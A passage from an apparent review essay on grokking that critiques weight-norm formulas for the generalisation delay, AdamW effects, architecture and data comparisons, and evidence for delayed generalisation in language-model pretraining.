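For λ between 0.1 and 1, every run generalised, but the rescaled delay fell by 31% instead of staying constant. Dividing by the logarithm made the agreement worse, because delay times λ varied less without it, staying between about 990 and 1,260. The logarithm rose from 1.94 to 2.28 over this range, so the delay should have fallen less than tenfold, but it fell about twelvefold.

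V_post also can't be the critical value, because the network generalised while its norm was still falling towards that value. At λ = 1 the delay was about 990 steps, whereas even undisturbed decay would have needed 1,140 steps to bring the norm down to V_post.

### Learning rate, modulus and operation

The March results agree less well with the formula when the learning rate changes. Reducing η twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, increased the mean generalisation time 119-fold, from 840 to 100,350 steps. The product of η and this time should be roughly constant, but it rose from 1.68 to 10.04. The paper reports an R² of 0.92 for a straight-line fit of generalisation time against 1/η, but the line gives negative times at the two largest learning rates.

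Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. But as the modulus grew, the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. When half the table is used for training, a larger modulus also gives the network more training pairs per number, which could shorten the delay whether or not the norm matters. The published norms reproduce these predictions only at the rate 2ηλ. With the slower fitted rate given in the paper as the basis for its predictions, every predicted delay would be about 40% longer.

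On multiplication modulo 97, the delay was 3.5 times as long as on addition. The paper attributes this to the larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 1.2 times as large.

### A calibrated formula for AdamW

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) replaced the ideal decay rate of the squared norm, 2ηλ, with a measured one. They trained on 40% of the table and used the full training set at every step. In a one-layer transformer, the measured rate was about 0.24 times the ideal rate.

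To measure this rate, they fitted a straight line to ln V between the fitting and generalisation times and kept the 39 fits with R² above 0.9. These fits have a median R² of 0.97, but this is weak evidence that the norm usually decays exponentially, because the selection removed the trajectories that a straight line fitted poorly, and because any smoothly falling curve can easily give a high R². The value of 0.24 also describes only the selected trajectories.

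An exponential that levels off above zero fits better, and AdamW gives a reason to expect one. It divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so even tiny, noisy gradients can produce steps of about η. These steps add to the norm while weight decay reduces it. For N independent weights taking random steps of size η, the two effects balance at

V = ηN/(2λ).

With about 220,000 weights, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, this gives 110. The measured squared norm ended at about 470, so random steps alone may not explain the floor. When Truong and colleagues allowed for a floor, the decay rate was 0.31 to 0.86 times the ideal rate, depending on the setting. Part of the apparent slowdown therefore comes from fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens out. The March rate of 1.41ηλ, from a fit that also allowed for a floor, is 0.7 times the ideal rate, within this range.

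For their predictions, they calibrated the formula on ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97. These gave a decay rate of 0.252 times the ideal and V_c = 2,501. A transformer with V_fit = 11,800 should then have a delay of

ln(11,800/2,501) / (0.252 × 0.002) ≈ 3,100 steps.

On 26 transformer runs with other learning rates and weight decays, the mean error was 17.7%, although the delays spanned a 41-fold range. Changing only the random start varies the delay by about 20%. In these runs, reducing the learning rate twentyfold raised the median generalisation time 21-fold, as predicted. The upper limit on weight decay also differed from the March study, as three runs at λ = 2 generalised after a median of only 1,400 steps.

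Most of this accuracy comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). Transformers at the calibration setting generalised after about 3,000 steps. Scaling this number by 1/(ηλ) alone gives the median times at the other nine settings with an average error of about 23%. A regression by Truong and colleagues gives similar evidence. The delay varied as η^(−1.02) and λ^(−1.26), close to the predicted powers of −1. The delay should also have been proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio, but the fitted power was −0.91 instead of 1, with an R² of only 0.08.

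The mean error was 18.0% when eight runs of a network without attention were added. These runs are only a partial test on a new architecture, because four of the ten calibration runs used the same kind of network. With other moduli included, the mean error over 46 runs rose to 23.3%, and at p = 53 it was 69.5%. The critical value changed with the modulus, from 1,203 at p = 53 to 3,345 at p = 113.

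The ratio V_c/V_fit was more stable, at about 0.195 for the one-layer transformer, and Truong and colleagues suggest using it instead. But if this ratio were constant, the logarithm in the delay formula would be constant too, so the delay would depend only on the decay rate and measuring the norm at the fitting time would not improve the prediction.

### Freezing, releasing and shrinking the weights

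Truong and colleagues also intervened at the fitting time, holding the norm at its current value in three runs by rescaling the weights after every step, and switching off weight decay in three others. None of these six runs generalised within 30,000 steps, while all three ordinary runs generalised within about 4,000. Weight decay therefore caused this network to generalise as early as it did, although other networks have grokked without weight decay while their norm rose.

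Another experiment multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once, which lowered V by 19%. The calibrated formula predicts that this would shorten the delay by about 420 steps. The median delay instead rose by 80 steps, with a 95% interval for the change of −353 to +419. The predicted change lies just outside this interval, but the evidence is weak because there were only three pairs of runs. This result would be expected if generalisation depends on the direction of the weights, which uniform rescaling doesn't change.

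The runs that generalised had turned by about 47° from their direction at the fitting time when test accuracy rose. Those with a frozen norm or no weight decay had turned by only 10° to 13° at the end. Truong and colleagues prove that, near the first fit, the angle must satisfy at least

sin(angle) ≥ M / (2G‖θ_fit‖),

apart from error terms. Here M is the change in scores needed to correct enough test predictions, and G is the largest change in a score per unit change in the weights. They report that this predicts the observed 47°, but the calculation leaves out the factor of 2. With M = 800, G = 10 and ‖θ_fit‖ = 109, the formula gives about 22°. The theorem is compatible with the measurements but does not predict when the network generalises.

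Measurements revealed a more accurate regularity. The product of ‖θ_fit‖ and the sine of the angle at generalisation varied by less than 2% across the five moduli. Its value at p = 89 predicts an angle of 47.2° at p = 97, and the measured angle was 47.8°. This relates the angle to the norm but doesn't determine how fast the weights turn.

### Holding the norm fixed

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) applies its intervention throughout training. The main experiments used a network with one hidden layer and no attention. In ordinary training, its weight norm at generalisation was nearly the same whether it trained on 30% or 65% of the table. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate altered the generalisation time sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%.

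This apparent threshold varied with weight decay, with the norm at generalisation falling from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 49 at λ = 3. Truong and colleagues note that this is consistent with an equilibrium between weight decay and the gradient. If the norm has nearly settled, networks that generalise at very different times will do so at nearly the same norm.

They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at ρ times its usual value at generalisation. The network generalised at every norm they tested in the main range, from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, and the time it took grew as

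t_gen ∝ e^(7.5ρ).

A 10% higher norm therefore roughly doubled the generalisation time. Four moduli shared this exponent. The smallest modulus did not fit the pattern. Above ρ ≈ 1.25, the time grew more slowly than the formula predicts.

This exponential law and the logarithmic one describe different delays. The logarithmic law gives the time that weight decay takes to reduce a high norm to a lower one. In the new experiment the norm never falls, because the rescaling undoes the uniform shrinkage from weight decay at each step. The delay is therefore the time the network needs to find a general solution at a given norm, which does not have to scale as 1/(ηλ).

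Both laws could apply to the same network. If learning is very slow while the norm is high, almost all progress happens after the norm has fallen, so most of the delay is the time the norm takes to fall. The logarithm would then describe the wait before learning speeds up, and the exponential would describe how much it speeds up. However, the exponent is measured, and no derivation yet connects it to the features the network forms.

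A higher norm also means that a step of a given length turns the weights through a smaller angle, but this alone can't explain the result. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 would slow the turning by a factor of only about 1.35, whereas the generalisation time rose about ninefold.

The experiment suggests another explanation for the six failures in the first-passage study. The runs with a frozen norm stayed at more than twice the norm at which similar runs generalised, so they might have generalised if trained for much longer. But those transformers used layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so weakens the link between weight size and output size. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation altered the effect of the total norm. In an attention network without layer normalisation, the generalisation time again grew exponentially, with an exponent of about 15 instead of 7.5.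 A single rescaling had little lasting effect, as in the earlier study.

They also cite evidence that the norm alone does not determine the delay. Minegishi and colleagues found that a suitably chosen sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm.

### The same ηλ with different data and architectures

Kim's modular addition runs also tested how the delay depends on momentum. On a logarithmic plot of the delay against (1 − β)/(ηλ), the slope was 1.01, and the predicted slope was 1. This supports the scaling, but it does not show that the delay in steps can be predicted from the network and its data. Kim's theory also does not explain why test accuracy rises abruptly.

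Comparing studies shows how much the formula leaves out. The transformers in the table all learned addition modulo 97 using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

| Study | Share of the table used for training | Mean or typical delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | 50% | 1,000 |
| First-passage study by Truong and colleagues | 40% | 2,800 |
| Manir and Rupa | 20% | 50,800 |

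In all three cases, 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps. At the decay rate calibrated in the first-passage study, the squared norm would have to fall by a factor of more than a hundred billion to account for the last delay. The networks also differ in width and other details, but Power and colleagues had already found that the delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks. A norm threshold doesn't explain this unless the theory also predicts how the threshold and the speed of learning depend on the data.

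Manir and Rupa conclude that architecture matters less than optimisation and weight decay. Their transformer's mean delay was only 1.11 times the 45,600 steps of a four-layer network without attention. They call the conditions matched, but each architecture had its own optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. The transformer used AdamW, and the other network used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, η = 0.03 and λ = 0.0005. Both networks can therefore generalise in about the same time with suitable settings, but architecture might still affect the delay if the settings were identical.

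Depth affected whether the networks generalised. Four of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer networks generalised, but none of five plain four-layer networks did within 400,000 steps at the same settings. Three of five eight-layer networks generalised, with a mean delay of about 33,000 steps. The eight-layer networks also had layer normalisation, twice the width, and residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

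The activation function mattered too. In one set of four-layer networks, all five with GELU units (a smooth alternative to ReLU) generalised after 45,600 steps on average, while the five with ReLU units took 196,800. In another set, no GELU network generalised, but two of the five ReLU networks did. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to stronger weight decay, which they think kept the GELU networks from memorising. But the two sets also differed in width and learning rate, and their values of ηλ were almost the same (0.000015 and 0.00002) despite the different results.

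### What adaptive optimisers change

AdamW can fit the training data even when weight decay is strong enough to stop plain gradient descent from learning. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, plain gradient descent failed to fit the addition table in both the March and May studies. In the March runs, weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero. AdamW enlarges small gradients, so its learning steps can offset the decay.

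The failed runs show only that λ = 1 was too strong for plain gradient descent in that network. They do not establish the broader claim in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that grokking depends on an optimiser that separates memorisation from weight decay. Manir and Rupa's networks grokked under stochastic gradient descent with much weaker decay.

Because AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, momentum shouldn't speed up the decay of the weights, although Kim proves this only for non-adaptive optimisers.

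Adam's rescaling of gradients can also destabilise training. The rescaling uses an average of squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps. This average becomes very small after a long stretch of tiny gradients. If the gradients then suddenly grow and keep the same sign, Adam with standard settings can move a weight by more than 6η in a single step before the average catches up. The first-passage study's argument that adaptive steps never exceed η fails during such a burst.

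In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described similar oscillations before grokking, with spikes in the loss, and called them slingshots. Manir and Rupa say slingshots may explain why the delay varied four times as much between random starts in their transformers as in their networks without attention. The transformer delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps. But their two-layer networks varied even more without an adaptive optimiser, so the spread alone is not evidence of slingshots. If spikes do trigger generalisation, a formula based on smooth decay of the norm would have to predict when the spikes occur.

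### Forecasting the delay during training

A forecast is useful only if it comes before the network generalises. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proposes one that starts at the fitting time. It records V_fit, follows the norm for up to 100 more steps, and fits an exponential that levels off at a floor C. With r for the fitted decay rate, the predicted delay is

ln(V_fit/C) / r.

When V_fit is much larger than C, this is the time at which V has fallen to about 2C. The fitted curve approaches the floor but never reaches it. At the rate measured in the March study, the norm covers only about 13% of the distance to the floor in 100 steps, so a small error in the early curve can greatly change the estimate of C.

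In 60 runs at one setting, the mean error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too long. The delay varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 19% of its mean. If the delays were roughly normally distributed, always guessing the average from earlier runs would give a mean error of about 15%, making it more accurate than the forecasts. A correction factor would help because nearly all the forecasts were too long, but it would also have to come from completed runs.

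The calibrated formula of Truong and colleagues predicts the delay better when learning rate and weight decay change. It needs only V_fit from the new run, and a decay rate and critical norm from earlier runs on the same task. Its error of nearly 70% at p = 53 shows the risk of using it on a different task.

Forecasting whether a network will generalise is a separate problem from forecasting when. In 2023, Notsawo and colleagues used oscillations early in training to predict whether grokking would occur, but not how long it would take. In the norm-based forecast, a small gap between V_fit and C is a warning that generalisation is unlikely. All 60 runs in the forecast's main test used a setting at which the network reliably generalised, so the test could not measure how often this warning is right.

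## What carries over to realistic networks and language models

Even on modular arithmetic, a delay formula calibrated at one modulus can be wrong by 70% at another. Language model training breaks most of the assumptions behind these formulas, and researchers who report grokking in language models often measure something other than the delay the formulas predict.

### Assumptions that ordinary training breaks

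The solvable models train on a small dataset many times over. Manir and Rupa used all 1,882 of their training pairs at every step, so a run of 400,000 steps used each pair 400,000 times. They kept the training set small deliberately, because their networks generalise without grokking's characteristic delay when trained on a larger share of the possible pairs. Language-model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, instead goes through a huge corpus about once.

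Most of the theory also assumes full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate, whereas pretraining uses small random batches and a learning rate that changes on a schedule. The schedule is easy to allow for. Xu and colleagues expect their analysis to hold for a decaying learning rate, and under such a schedule weight decay shrinks an unconstrained weight by the factor

exp(−λ Σₜ ηₜ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. The sum of the learning rates so far therefore replaces ηt in the formulas. Random batches are harder to include, because their noise can itself move a network from one perfect fit to another.

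A solvable model learns one task, so it has one generalisation time at a given threshold. A language model learns many abilities at different times, and its training loss averages over all of them, so a late jump in one ability would hardly show.

In most of the solved models, an exact rule determines every label. In text, several words can follow the same opening, so the loss on fresh text can't reach zero. "Fitting" therefore has to mean getting close to the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows exactly.

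The theorems of Lyu and colleagues assume very large initial weights, and Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the initial weights to induce grokking on images and film reviews. The assumption matters less for modular arithmetic, where transformers grok from standard initial weights.

### Why a single pass leaves little room for a gap

If every training batch contains only examples the model hasn't seen, the loss on each batch, measured before the model updates on it, is an estimate of the test loss. The training curve is then a noisy version of the test curve, so one can't improve long before the other.

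If measured again, the loss on old batches would be slightly lower than on new ones because the model has trained on them, but the solvable models imply that this difference shrinks as the data grow. With η = 0.01, Levi and colleagues' linear regression formula gives a delay of less than seven steps at γ = 0.01, and in Kumar and colleagues' mean-field theory the gap between the losses shrinks in proportion to γ.

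Capacity also limits memorisation. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) estimated that small transformers can store about 0.785 bits of random information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 60 million parameters could store about 47 million bits, or about a quarter of a bit per token (a word or part of a word) for a corpus of 200 million tokens. This estimate is rough because the 0.785 figure comes from much smaller networks.

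Spare capacity alone doesn't produce grokking, however. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the table for modular division. Some models could have memorised their training set several times over by this estimate, yet generalised without a delay. To explain this, they compared two times. The generalisation time was the number of passes, or epochs, that a model needed to reach 99% test accuracy on division. The memorisation time was the number it needed to fit an equally large set of random labels. If f is the information in the random labels divided by the model's estimated capacity, the memorisation time was roughly

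12 e^(11f) epochs

for f between 0.02 and 0.5. This gives about 36 epochs at f = 0.1 and about 3,000 at f = 0.5.

Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the data. Larger models memorised faster, and grokking began near the model size at which memorising the data and learning the rule took equal time. Across ten moduli, the rank correlation between this predicted size and the observed size was 0.99, though the observed size was typically 32% below the prediction. Some correlation is expected because both sizes increase with the modulus, but the predicted size was also a better predictor of the onset than the modulus alone.

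Song and Ye then fitted curves to both times and extrapolated them. Above a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the curves no longer cross, so no model of any size should grok consistently. In their tests, a few model sizes still grokked in all ten runs at moduli 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The training set grows roughly as the square of the modulus, so this is a small-scale example of grokking fading as the amount of data increases. Song and Ye found that these empirical fits must be recalibrated for each training set-up.

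A model trained on fresh data can still learn late. Its training and test losses may stay high for a long time and then fall together, as they do in Kumar and colleagues' network when its output scale is small. A substantial gap between the two losses could open only for material that the model fits much earlier than the rest, such as phrases that recur often in the corpus.

### The case against grokking as a practical concern

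In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case with little bearing on practice. They say it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have induced it on other kinds of data by greatly scaling up the initial weights, but according to the paper, every known study without this step reports ordinary generalisation. They also cite failed attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings.

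They conclude that explaining grokking for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. To show how easy it is to produce such an explanation, they rounded a network's parameters and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance during grokking and during double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, but nobody would expect a theory based on it to predict anything new.

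Jeffares and van der Schaar still recommend studying grokking as an extreme case for testing broad theories of deep learning. It needs little computing power and is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Weight decay, rounding errors and changing features are also present in ordinary training, and they are easier to isolate in a setting that exaggerates their effects. Their example is softmax collapse, which Prieto and colleagues discovered by studying grokking.

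That example also shows the limits of the reply, because the remedies for softmax collapse helped little on larger tasks. A mechanism can operate in a large network without much effect. The solvable models do better than the prime-number theory because they predict the effect of changing λ or the amount of data, but those predictions have to be tested outside the setting in which they were derived.

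### Reasoning over facts, long after fitting

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), gives the clearest example of a long delay before generalisation in a larger transformer. They trained a model with eight layers, each 768 units wide, on invented facts about 2,000 entities, using 200 types of relation. Each entity had 20 facts of the form "A's wife is B". They also trained the model on inferred facts that chain two of these together, such as where A's wife was born, then tested whether it could complete inferred facts it had not seen.

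The model exceeded 99% training accuracy after about 14,000 steps, by which point its test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2%. Test accuracy approached 100% only after about 700,000 steps, roughly 50 times as many. The delay is defined here as in the solvable models, with training and test examples drawn from the same source and accuracy measured on both.

Wang and colleagues used batches of 512, so a long delay before generalisation doesn't require full-batch training. But the data followed an exact rule, and the model went over them more than a thousand times. The experiment extends grokking to a larger network and a new task, but its conditions are far from those of pretraining.

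They found that stronger weight decay sped up generalisation, but they did not fit a formula for the delay. With their learning rate η = 0.0001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps. Generalisation took about seven times this long, assuming the learning rate stayed constant. This falls within the range found in different studies of modular addition, where delays were between one and about 50 times 1/(ηλ), but that range is too wide for this to be a strong test.

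Another of their results is harder to explain if weight decay alone sets the delay. They increased the number of entities while keeping the ratio of inferred facts to basic facts at 9, and the number of epochs needed to generalise hardly changed. At a fixed batch size, a larger dataset has more steps per epoch, so the number of steps must have grown in proportion to the data. Weight decay acts once per step, so if it alone set the delay, the number of steps would have stayed about the same and the number of epochs would have fallen.

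### Critical data size

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu et al., 2024) applies the idea of a critical data size to language models. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of this line of work, models generalise faster as the data grow beyond the critical size. The critical size is an amount of data, so finding it doesn't test a formula for how long generalisation is delayed.

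Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. Raising the ratio of inferred to basic facts sped up generalisation, but raising the number of facts at a fixed ratio did not. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set, so the delay disappeared.

Their explanation is based on how many facts each mechanism must store. With A basic facts and φ inferred facts per basic fact, memorising everything means storing A(1 + φ) facts. The generalising mechanism looks up one basic fact in the lower layers and a second in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each, or 2A facts. Memorising therefore requires at least (1 + φ)/2 times as many stored facts, which is about 4 times as many at φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times as many at φ = 18, regardless of A.

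This refines the theory of Varma and colleagues more than it contradicts it. Their critical size applies to a fixed task, and adding entities makes the task larger because the generalising mechanism has more facts to store. The ratio can also be read more simply as the share of possible inferences used for training. Wang and colleagues drew the inferred training facts from 95% of the basic facts, which gave about 19 possible inferences for each basic fact in that 95%. A ratio of 7.2 therefore means training on 38% of the possible inferences, and 18 means training on 95%. The delay on modular addition also shrinks as the share of the table used for training grows.

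The model did not learn to combine the other 5% of basic facts in two million steps, although it had memorised each of them. Training did not reward storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers if that fact never appeared as the second link of a chain. When the upper and lower layers shared their weights, the model began to generalise to these facts, though much more slowly. The same network can therefore generalise to one kind of test question but apparently never to another, however long it trains.

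### Looking for a delay during pretraining

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues looked for delayed generalisation in ordinary pretraining in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026). They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

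To imitate a training and a test set, they identified the phrase that determines the right answer in each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed pairs. The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model, trained from three random starts.

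| Grammatical test | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

A lag counted as significant if fewer than 5% of random splits of the same pairs produced a lag at least as long. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 tests and kept these six, after removing those that the model learned too early, too late or not at all, and those that did not suit the method. The filters did not require exposed pairs to come first.

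Of the pretraining studies, this one comes closest to the solvable models' definition, because it applies the same measure and threshold to both groups. But the model had no grammar labels to fit, and it could have learned the rule for unexposed pairs from other phrases. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared after the model had passed the threshold, as long as it appeared within the 2,000 steps. Phrases that occur in web text probably also contain more common words, which could make exposed pairs easier from the start. Random splits can't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words equally.

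The experiment didn't test a delay formula. Weight decay probably didn't cause these lags, because the learning rate never exceeded 0.001. Even with λ = 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues used, weight decay would shrink a weight by less than a tenth in 900 steps.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and sends each input through only some of its components, called experts. They tested ten checkpoints from its pretraining on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge, using 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each area. They counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and recorded which benchmark questions it answered correctly.

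In one study, researchers matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found that a language model's accuracy on the questions rose well after its loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. The researchers call this "local grokking" because different groups went through it at different times.

This differs from the delay in the solvable models. Predicting the next word of a text and answering a mathematics question are different tasks, and the second may simply be harder. In a single pass through the data, the loss on a text can also be low before the model trains on it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might count this as generalisation. Muckatira and colleagues object that the training measure has no held-out set and that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the result is due to pretraining.

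Li and colleagues worked with the checkpoints of one finished run, so they could not vary η or λ to test a formula. They found that the routes of different texts through the experts became more alike after memorisation. Within each area, the average difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. Each correlation is based on at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not they are related. Their theoretical bound on test error depends on the complexity of the routes but does not include training time.

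### Robustness that arrives late

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) studied how networks improve late in training on adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. Song and Ye describe the experiments as using standard datasets, and Li and colleagues report that the boundaries between classes in image classifiers became smoother during this phase.

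In this result, accuracy on altered inputs improves late, while the solvable models measure performance on new examples from the original source. A network can do well on new examples early and become robust to altered inputs late, which would not count as grokking under the definition used in the solvable models. Their formulas for the delay in test loss or accuracy therefore don't apply to this result.

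Linear classification suggests why robustness might lag behind accuracy. The margin is the smallest change to a training input that can flip the classifier's answer. Soudry and colleagues proved that it keeps slowly approaching its maximum long after the classifier has fitted its data, so robustness on the training examples can keep improving while accuracy stays the same. This may not explain the behaviour of deep image classifiers, because their boundaries are not flat.

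### Predictions that could be checked at scale

The dependence on weight decay is the easiest prediction to test in a large model. One could invent facts that follow a known rule, repeat some of them many times in the pretraining corpus and hold out the rest. The delay, as the solvable models define it, would be the time from when the loss on the repeated facts falls below a threshold to when the loss on the held-out facts falls below the same threshold. Starting several runs from one checkpoint, each with a different weight decay λ, would show whether generalisation always comes at the same value of λ Σₜ ηₜ. Changing how often the facts recur, with λ fixed, would show whether the number of repetitions matters more, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest.

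The same facts could test the effect of data. The delay should depend on the share of possible inferences that appear in the corpus, and should vanish when that share is large. One could also give some of the facts random answers and measure how long the model takes to fit them, which would extend Song and Ye's comparison of memorisation and generalisation times. They consider rigorously defining the generalisation time on natural data a major remaining task, and a planted rule would avoid that problem.

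Testing whether the delay depends on feature learning would require computing the network's kernel on a few hundred of the facts, once when the model has fitted the repeated facts and again when it generalises. If kernel regression with the earlier kernel predicts the held-out facts well, the features needed to generalise were already present and the delay had some other cause. If only the later kernel predicts them well, the features changed in a useful way during the delay.

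A critical weight norm is a poorer candidate. Recording the norm takes very little compute, but many large models normalise their activations, which already complicated the norm's effect in small transformers. The norm of the whole network also combines the weights used for the planted rule with those used for everything else the model has learned.
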